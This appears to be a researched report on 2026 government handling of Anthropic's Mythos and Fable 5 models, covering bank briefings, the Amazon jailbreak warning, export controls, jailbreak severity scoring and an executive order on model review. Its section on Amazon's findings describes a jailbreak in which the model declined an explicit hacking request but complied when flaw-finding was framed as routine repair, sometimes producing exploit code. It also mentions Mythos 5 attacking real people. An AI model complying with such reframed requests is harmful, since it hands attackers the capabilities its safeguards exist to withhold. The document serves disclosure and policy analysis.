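Canada's finance ministry and central bank met with bank executives within days, on 10 April, and a ministry spokesperson confirmed that they had discussed Anthropic's model. The US Treasury had not confirmed that its own meeting covered the model.

In Britain, the Bank of England used the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a standing body through which banks and authorities prepare for disruption. The Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and the National Cyber Security Centre were to join the Bank in briefing senior executives from banks, insurers and exchanges (The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*). Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported that the group met on 22 April and declared the industry "prepared" for frontier AI, although the main British lenders had not yet been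 able to run the model on their own systems.

British banks were still waiting for access in late May. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis but that access had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration" (iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*). In mid-July, Harriet Rees, another of the British Treasury's advisers, told Seers that only a very small number of banks in Britain had access, mainly the local operations of US lenders. Anthropic said it had begun to supply the newer Mythos 5 outside the United States. The British government knew more about Mythos Preview than British banks did, because UK AISI had tested it in April. But a bank can't use a government test of the model's abilities on a simulated network to find the weak parts of its own software.

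The ECB, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, first gathered information about the model so that it could question banks on their readiness (Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026)). It also held calls with the banks' chief risk officers. In May, Frank Elderson, vice-chair of its supervisory arm, acknowledged that euro area banks lacked access to the model, but said this made action more urgent and was no excuse for inaction.

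Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, argued that all relevant institutions should have access to the model, partly because limiting it to a few would distort competition (Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026)). His colleague Michael Theurer called on the European Commission and national governments to officially request access from Anthropic "or rather the United States" (The Star's *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026)). Theurer evidently thought Washington controlled access as much as Anthropic did, and Bailey's experience a month later suggests he was right.

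Anthropic was also due to brief the Financial Stability Board on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the global financial system, according to a *Financial Times* report of 18 May relayed by Reuters. Bailey, who chairs the board, had requested the briefing. The board coordinates financial rules across the G20 economies, and its members include the ECB and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). It said only that it welcomed engagement with Anthropic and other firms. The planned briefing is the clearest reported way for the IMF to get information from Anthropic itself, but a plan is weaker evidence than a confirmed meeting.

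### What Congress heard

Members of Congress mostly followed the news and then questioned officials. On 3 June, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, questioned Bessent before the Senate Finance Committee, and Bessent defended the administration's voluntary approach to AI security (FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026)). The next day, eight weeks after the meeting at the Treasury, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Bessent that the administration's deregulation was leaving the financial system exposed to AI-enabled attacks (Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Secretary Bessent on Cybersecurity Resilience of Financial Sector* (2026)).

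Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, also had a private source. On 11 June he told a Banking Committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and he attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. The hearing's four witnesses came from a trade association and three research organisations (Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026)), and none represented the NSA.

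The remark attracted little attention at first, even after *The Economist* reported it on 14 June. Its meaning changed as it spread. Warner had said "our classified systems", which could mean the whole government's, but Tom's Hardware described them as the NSA's.

On 23 June, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a narrower version (SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*). The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model together under Project Glasswing, and that it had found flaws in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. In IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), security practitioners warned against hype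 but advised organisations to isolate old systems that they cannot easily modernise.

The two accounts differ on the most important point, which is whether the model broke into systems or only found flaws in them. Mythos Preview could often do both in Anthropic's tests, so Warner's version is possible. But he was recounting a conversation from memory, in one sentence, and the official was anonymous and may have had reasons to downplay the result. Neither said how many systems the agencies tested, or whether the model started from inside the network, where attacks are much easier. The narrower claim, that the model found flaws, is safer to rely on because both accounts support it.

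### Whether the Pentagon dispute got in the way

Throughout these exchanges, Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court. Its contracts barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion). President Trump had already posted that his administration "will not do business with them again!"

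The Pentagon had used two separate laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal judge in California found over the summer that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

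Anthropic and federal officials kept talking after Hegseth's decision. About a month later, before the launch, Anthropic briefed two federal agencies, and Bessent acted on the concern. On 17 April, Amodei went to the White House to meet Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, and the White House called the meeting "productive and constructive" (Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026)). Trump, asked about it that day, said he had "no idea" (CP24 (2026)).

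The dispute seems to have done more to complicate the government's own use of the model. Nine days after the announcement, officials were still negotiating how federal agencies could use it (Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026)). In late April, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the supply-chain label (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Some delay was likely anyway, because any new technology for federal use needs a period of technical evaluation, a White House official told Fortune (2026). Still, agencies that wanted to scan their own software with the model faced a legal obstacle that JPMorgan Chase did not.

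The exchange continued despite the label, even inside the Defense Department. The NSA is part of the department, and by June its director had evidently told a senator what Anthropic's model could do to classified systems.

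## Amazon's warning about Claude Fable 5, June 2026

In April 2026, US officials learned about Claude Mythos Preview from Anthropic itself. In June, Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, warned them about the model's successor two days after it went on sale. The next day, the Commerce Department imposed export controls, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before limited the release of a frontier model.

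### The release and the warning, 9 to 11 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, outside firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total red-teaming Fable 5's safeguards, and none of them had found a universal jailbreak.

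The testers had found weaknesses, though. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 described a partial success by UK AISI. The institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and within days extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Anyone who had followed the testing could therefore expect people to get past some of the safeguards soon after release.

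A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* that the company had told the government about the planned release date several times and the government had not objected. But several sources said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that officials had also made clear that this release would be the first test case for the executive order on AI that President Trump had signed a week earlier.

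Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 after it went on sale, found a way past some of its safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. The exact date is not public. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘Fix this code’* that it was also unclear why Amazon ran the tests.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had led the administration's response to Mythos since April, and Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He described the jailbreak but also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. Two sources familiar with Amazon gave this account to Herrera and Nolan. That night, Amazon shared its researchers' report with officials, according to Axios.

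In that account, the warning was almost an accident. But Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, notes that a source familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon said publicly only that it was "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks". That wording fits the source's account slightly better, but Amazon would not discuss details. If officials did ask, they were already looking for problems with Fable 5 before Jassy raised one.

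At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's stronger model. Neither outlet named the five or described their evidence. They may have found something of their own, reproduced Amazon's result or repeated it without checking, and these possibilities would not be equally good reasons to act.

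### Amazon's interests

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023. It also sells access to Claude through its cloud service, AWS, and was a launch partner in Project Glasswing. But Amazon's own AI models compete with Claude.

As an investor and reseller, Amazon stood to lose money if Fable 5 disappeared, so it is unlikely to have set out to have it shut down. But Amazon was also a competitor with something to gain, and it had cloud customers to protect from attackers. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected his remarks to lead to export controls, though they thought he almost certainly knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration. One Amazon engineer told them that colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched". Amazon then stepped back from the negotiations.

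### Friday 12 June

The main events of the day, in Eastern Time, were as follows:

- **Early in the day.** Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to an official quoted by Axios.
- **1 pm.** The government called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat". This comes from a source at Anthropic, who said that the company had no earlier warning and got no further details.
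- **Afternoon.** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued his case in three calls with about six senior officials, including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to Digital Today. Bessent told him that he was making a bad decision.
- **5:21 pm.** Anthropic received Lutnick's letter imposing the controls.
- **About 10 pm.** Users lost access to Fable 5.

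President Trump had approved the decision, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

The letter required government approval before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use the models, and it warned of criminal and civil penalties. US export rules treat giving a technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the restriction covered many of Anthropic's employees. The letter did not order Anthropic to close the models to everyone, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users. One legal researcher told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

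### How the controls ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday to meet officials, but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. According to press accounts, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible for any current model.

The government settled for less. On 26 June it let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company worked closely with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of attempts. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

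Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. Anthropic had not needed the department's approval to launch the model three weeks earlier. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but said the affair showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

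### Whether Anthropic refused a fix

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's version in a post on X on Saturday 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the administration had then reluctantly issued the controls. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that Sacks accused Anthropic of putting the consumer product ahead of safety.

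A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. The source said the first call contained no details, only the request to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

Both sides say Amodei argued that the finding was narrow and did not justify a withdrawal, and Anthropic made the same argument publicly that evening. It evidently declined to take the model down voluntarily. The two sides disagree about whether officials gave Anthropic the option of a fix instead. Anthropic could have paused access within 90 minutes, but it probably could not have made a fix that quickly, since it developed and tested the new classifier over the following two and a half weeks. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". The evidence that Anthropic refused to pause access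 is much stronger than the evidence that it refused to make a fix.

They also disagree about what happened that morning. Senior White House officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate, but Anthropic's sources said the first call came at 1 pm. One official claimed the company had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. A log of the calls would settle most of this, but nobody is required to keep one when a warning is informal.

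### What evidence Anthropic saw

Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic said that evening that the government had given it "only" verbal evidence of a potential jailbreak. But Amazon had notified Anthropic of the finding, and Anthropic had reviewed a research report that it believed was the basis for the directive.

Anthropic could study the research, but it had to guess whether this was what worried the officials. According to Digital Today, the administration had asked the NSA to review Amazon's findings and had concluded that the evidence was sufficient. Anthropic did not mention that review in its statement. If the NSA had found something worse than Amazon had, Anthropic could not have responded to it.

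Anthropic may also have made matters worse by seeking a second opinion. It showed the report to Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, who sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department and has served on the federal Cyber Safety Review Board. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". It also did not help that Chris Krebs, a cybersecurity official whom Trump fired in his first term, vouched for her analysis. Her expertise was relevant, but it was unlikely to persuade officials who distrusted her.

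### Whether officials already wanted controls

The *Washington Post* reported on 15 June, citing two unnamed White House officials, that the administration had been considering export controls for several weeks before imposing them (Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*). Anthropic had shown the government a list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and the administration approved it. Anthropic then told officials about roughly 50 more that already had access, according to Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The *Post* also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

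*Wired* identified the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, and reported that SK Telecom lost access days before the controls (Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*). SK Telecom said there was no basis for linking it with China. A source close to Anthropic confirmed to Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company, and said Anthropic had done so quickly.

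Gizmodo fairly cautioned that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the *Post*, and that a story about earlier plans for controls makes Amazon's warning look less decisive. The part about the Korean company does not depend on the *Post*, since Anthropic's side confirmed the request, but the claim that officials wanted controls before the jailbreak rests on anonymous sources.

A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Nolan, citing the same outlet, wrote instead that the White House suspected such a group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. If that were true, the jailbreak would have been an emergency. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House did not raise Chinese access in its talks about the jailbreak.

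The directive's terms suggest that officials were concerned about foreign access. A jailbreak of Fable 5 is not an obvious reason to restrict Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners, and a ban on foreigners would not stop an American from using the jailbreak. When the government relaxed the controls, it let US organisations have Mythos 5 first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating wider access for foreign partners. On the other hand, officials first asked for a withdrawal that would have affected everyone, and they released Fable 5 once a new classifier was in place. Export controls may have been the fastest legal tool available. Amazon's warning probably prompted officials who already had reasons to want controls to act that Friday.

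### What Amazon's researchers had found

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source programs with publicly known flaws and on new programs in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused an explicit request to look for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the work as ordinary repair. They then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. This is Moussouris's account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She believed at the time that she was the only outside expert who had read the researchers' paper.

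She did not regard the result as a bypass. Programmers need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and check the repair, and she considered this the most valuable use of AI for defence. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her, according to Willison (2026).

Anthropic described the finding in similar terms but added that, in one case, Fable 5 produced code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. This detail may sound worse partly because of its wording, since a script that tests a repair by trying to trigger the flaw can also demonstrate an attack. Kahn noted that an attacker could use the same process to find weaknesses.

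Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models:

- Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5.
- All eight models that it tried could produce the same demonstration of an attack. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, older models.

If this is right, an attacker gained nothing from Fable 5 that was not available elsewhere. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an interest in the result. But others can easily check the claim, because the models are widely available and both Amazon and the government had the report. About 100 security professionals had already made the same general point in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. They argued that models of this class are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Their professional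 experience supports their point about other models, but the letter is weaker evidence about Amazon's paper, because apparently only one signatory, Moussouris, had read the paper.

CAISI examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and by then administration officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews. The summary also concerns the safeguards in general, so it does not establish how serious Amazon's finding was.

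Later independent testing was favourable too. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the nonprofit FAR.AI, measured how much it would cost an attacker to reliably get a model to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, but bypassing those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI published the results on 29 July, four weeks after Fable 5 returned with its new classifier, so they are only indirect evidence about the version that Amazon tested.

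Amazon still had reason to report the finding, because Fable 5 did something that its safeguards were meant to prevent. Anthropic called it a borderline case involving only routine defensive work, and said it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin. But the fuller rules that Anthropic published on 2 July list exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should refuse. The attack demonstration seems closer to exploit development than to routine repair, even if a weaker model could have written it.

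The claim that the workaround opened up the model's full hacking abilities has much less support. Mythos can, on its own, find several flaws and combine them into a complete attack, and neither Anthropic's account nor Moussouris's describes anything like that. If the claim was an exaggeration, it may have originated after the researchers wrote their report.

Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. She was partly right. The new classifier blocks the technique, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also flags harmless requests more often in everyday coding and debugging. In July, Moussouris was still complaining about "trigger-happy guardrails".

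### The case for acting at once

Officials did not have this evidence on 12 June, but Anthropic had been warning for two months that models of this class were too dangerous for the public. Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5, so its safety depended on its safeguards, and Amazon had just told the Treasury secretary that its staff had got past them. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they fell below the level that Mythos had set.

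The possible harms were also unequal, because Anthropic could restore a model within days but nobody could undo an attack on a bank or a hospital. A way around a classifier for one kind of request can also lead to a broader technique. In April, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS.

This is a good argument for a short pause to check the report, but a weaker one for controls that lasted 18 days and also took Mythos 5 from the partners who were using it to repair important software. The check did not need to take long. On the evening of the directive, Anthropic said it had already confirmed that other public models had the level of ability shown in the report. If the government's own testers had repeated that comparison on Friday afternoon, officials would have had an answer from people they trusted more than Amodei.

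On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed a standing process for such reports. CAISI and the NSA would receive new jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other developers' models, rate their severity and decide when to make them public. The response would depend on the rating and range from a simple repair to withdrawing the model.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could discourage AI companies from being transparent with the government (Nolan).

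### Scoring the finding

This dispute led Anthropic to propose, on 30 June, a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners were helping to draft it. The table applies the scale's four criteria to Amazon's finding.

| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes an attacker far beyond existing tools | Zero on Anthropic's comparison with weaker models; high if it opened up Mythos-level abilities, as officials believed |
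| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | Low to moderate: it worked on several flaws, but for one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little skill or effort | Moderate: the request was simple, but the researchers had to do several steps by hand |
| Discoverability | An attacker can easily obtain the technique | High: it was simple enough for others to stumble on, and the press had described it by 15 June |

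In the draft Anthropic published on 2 July, the four scores add up to the overall rating, and each step on the scale is several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the rating, for example if a jailbreak can't be fixed quickly, but they can't lower it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would rate 0, or "informational", because a zero for capability gain overrides the other scores.

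If officials were right about what the technique unlocked, the same finding could have scored near the top. The score would therefore have narrowed the argument between Amodei and Bessent without ending it. The one remaining question would have been whether other available models could do the same thing, which a laboratory can answer.

That answer changes with time. Anthropic's draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have been serious, but every scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero today. Officials who rely on the score therefore need to know what other models can currently do.

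CNAS's proposal also has four criteria. Two are close to Anthropic's breadth and discoverability, and a third, how dangerous the unlocked content is, resembles capability gain. The fourth, which differs from Anthropic's criteria, is whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long tasks where the model acts on its own. This matters for hacking because a complete attack usually takes many steps.

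Both proposals borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives software security flaws a standard severity score. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's score as explicitly modelled on CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that by November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body representing leading AI developers, had proposed a CVSS-style rating that covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. Those criteria closely match Anthropic's draft. The Forum's rating is still a proposal from the companies whose models it would rate, and it does not oblige any government to use it before acting.

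### What Anthropic promised to share

Anthropic made several commitments to the US government on the day that the controls ended. Some of them built on existing work. It promised to:

- give designated government partners earlier and wider access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help test them;
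- investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and notify the appropriate officials;
- share the new safeguards that it builds in response, so that the government can test them independently;
- send officials its reports on malicious use before publishing them;
- take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump's June order had created;
- set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests;
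- contribute evaluations and tools to a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Under the second promise, Anthropic would tell officials about a serious jailbreak itself, so they would no longer have to rely on an investor to tell them. But Anthropic decides what counts as "significant", and the promise to report "quickly" sets no deadline. The commitments include no penalty for failing to report. They are more specific than the April briefings but still voluntary.

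Anthropic has carried out some of the public parts of its plan. It published the draft score within two days and opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also said it was creating a team to watch the main channels for such reports around the clock. Outside researchers remain dissatisfied with how developers handle their reports. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Gleave complained that developers listen but dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act.

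It is harder to tell whether Anthropic has kept its promises to notify officials, because they do not require a public record of the notifications. The promises also applied only to the US government. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to UK AISI, which had helped to test Fable 5.

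## Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished review of new models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. The order invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before other organisations get them. Officials wrote the detailed rules over the next two months and did not publish them. While still writing the rules, they asked OpenAI to hold back a new model, GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed.

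### How the review works on paper

The order's text is public, as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, 60 days to set up a review with four parts:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, which measures how well a model can hack, and fix the threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model".
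2. The director of the NSA decides where that threshold lies and, on the usual reading, which models cross it. The director consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. A developer can ask for a decision while a model is still in development.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under conditions that protect confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
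4. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", which get the model early so that they can help to secure critical infrastructure.

In the order, the 30 days come before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", though press accounts often describe them as a period before public release. The order has no rule about how long those partners may have the model before everyone else does, or about what happens if officials have not finished when the 30 days run out.

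Taking part is voluntary. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Under a standard clause near the end, the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer who believed that officials had turned the review into a licence could not sue under the order itself.

Officials could learn more from this review than from President Biden's reporting requirement, under which companies submitted the results of their own tests. Under the new review, the NSA gets the model and can run its own tests. The Congressional Research Service says participating companies may also face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and their red-teaming results. UK AISI lacked this kind of information when it tried to explain why Mythos 5 had attacked real people. The research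 service also warned that storing such details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

The new review covers fewer risks than Biden's order, which included biology as well as hacking. Its benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that was dangerous in biology but ordinary at hacking would fall below the threshold. CAISI's tests still cover biology.

The government also wants to use these models. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA, which decides which models are powerful enough to need a review, belongs to the part of government most eager to have them.

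### The clearinghouse for software flaws

The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days, together with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. The clearinghouse handles flaws in ordinary software, such as operating systems, that people find with the help of AI. Companies do not use it to report jailbreaks or other problems with the models themselves, but officials may still learn something about the models from the number and severity of the flaws reported.

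The administration announced the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July. On a press call, which The Record covered in *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and an unnamed senior official explained how it works. Reports arrive through a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build. Staff check that each flaw is real and that nobody else is already working on it. Engineers from government and industry then decide which flaws to fix first. The senior official said that Anthropic's Mythos would help search for flaws. The government had lifted its export controls on the model two weeks earlier.

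Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. At its launch, the administration had not specified who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The Record reported that it was based in the Treasury. By September, the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) described it as jointly managed by the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department.

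Banks have a particular reason to hesitate before reporting weaknesses in their own systems. Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026) cites a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that such reports may give evidence to regulators or to customers who want to sue. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information offers some protection against both risks, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. The senior official told reporters that without the law the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Funding was also uncertain because the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the 2027 financial year, according to the Congressional Research Service.

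There is little public evidence of what Gold Eagle has achieved. The launch announcement, *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), reported that it had already begun to collect and rank flaws, but gave no figures and named no participating companies. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government's promises were overblown, though they expected the programme to help organisations decide what to repair first. That expectation seems fair, since according to Wiley, Gold Eagle mainly helps CISA sort a growing pile of AI-generated reports, which CISA passes to software makers through its existing disclosure platform. Companies still have to report actual attacks through other channels.

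### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

On Wednesday 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government had asked the company to release its next model first to a short list of trusted partners. He said officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". Stan (2026) relayed The Information's report of the message in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. According to Stan, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Less than two weeks earlier, officials had acted against Fable 5 only after it went on sale.

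The request came out of OpenAI's conversations with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross runs, and its Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Michael Kratsios runs. Neither office is a testing body like CAISI or the NSA.

OpenAI confirmed the arrangement on Friday 26 June, when it released GPT-5.6 to the first partners. In a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI said that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and that it was starting with a limited preview "at their request". Altman was blunter in his own post, calling it "bad news". He said that OpenAI had planned an open launch that day and promised general availability as fast as possible.

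Altman reportedly told his staff that the government would have a veto over each customer. OpenAI's public statement referred only to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which would be true if OpenAI had simply sent officials a list. The plan may have changed between Wednesday and Friday, or OpenAI may have chosen milder words for the public. The consultancy Stratfor wrote in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the federal government had vetted the partners, which is closer to Altman's reported account.

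It is also unclear how much officials knew about the model when they made the request. They had OpenAI's preview of its capabilities and were worried about how such a model could be misused. Stan mentions no test result or specific weakness behind that worry. The classified benchmark meant to show whether a model needed this treatment was not due until 1 August. Officials had good general reasons for caution after Mythos, but they may have had no agreed standard for judging GPT-5.6.

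A commentator at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, made this complaint the same day in *What Should Be Done* (2026), writing that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model cleared.

On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and GPT-5.6 went on general release the next day, 13 days after the preview began. The reports do not explain what had changed. OpenAI may have added safeguards, officials may have finished their tests, or the partners may have used the model without trouble.

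OpenAI followed the order in showing the model to the government first and then releasing it to partners whom officials had helped choose. But the delay that Altman complained about came after the partners had the model, and the order has no rules for that stage.

### The August framework

Officials finished the rules for the review, which they call a voluntary framework, by the 1 August deadline, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

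On Tuesday 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, also listed various smaller companies, but a source told Nolan (2026), for *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, that only a handful of companies attended. Forlini's sources called the document a draft, so officials may still have been willing to change it. According to Nolan, the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

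What the public knows of the contents comes from people briefed on these meetings, most of whom spoke to Axios.

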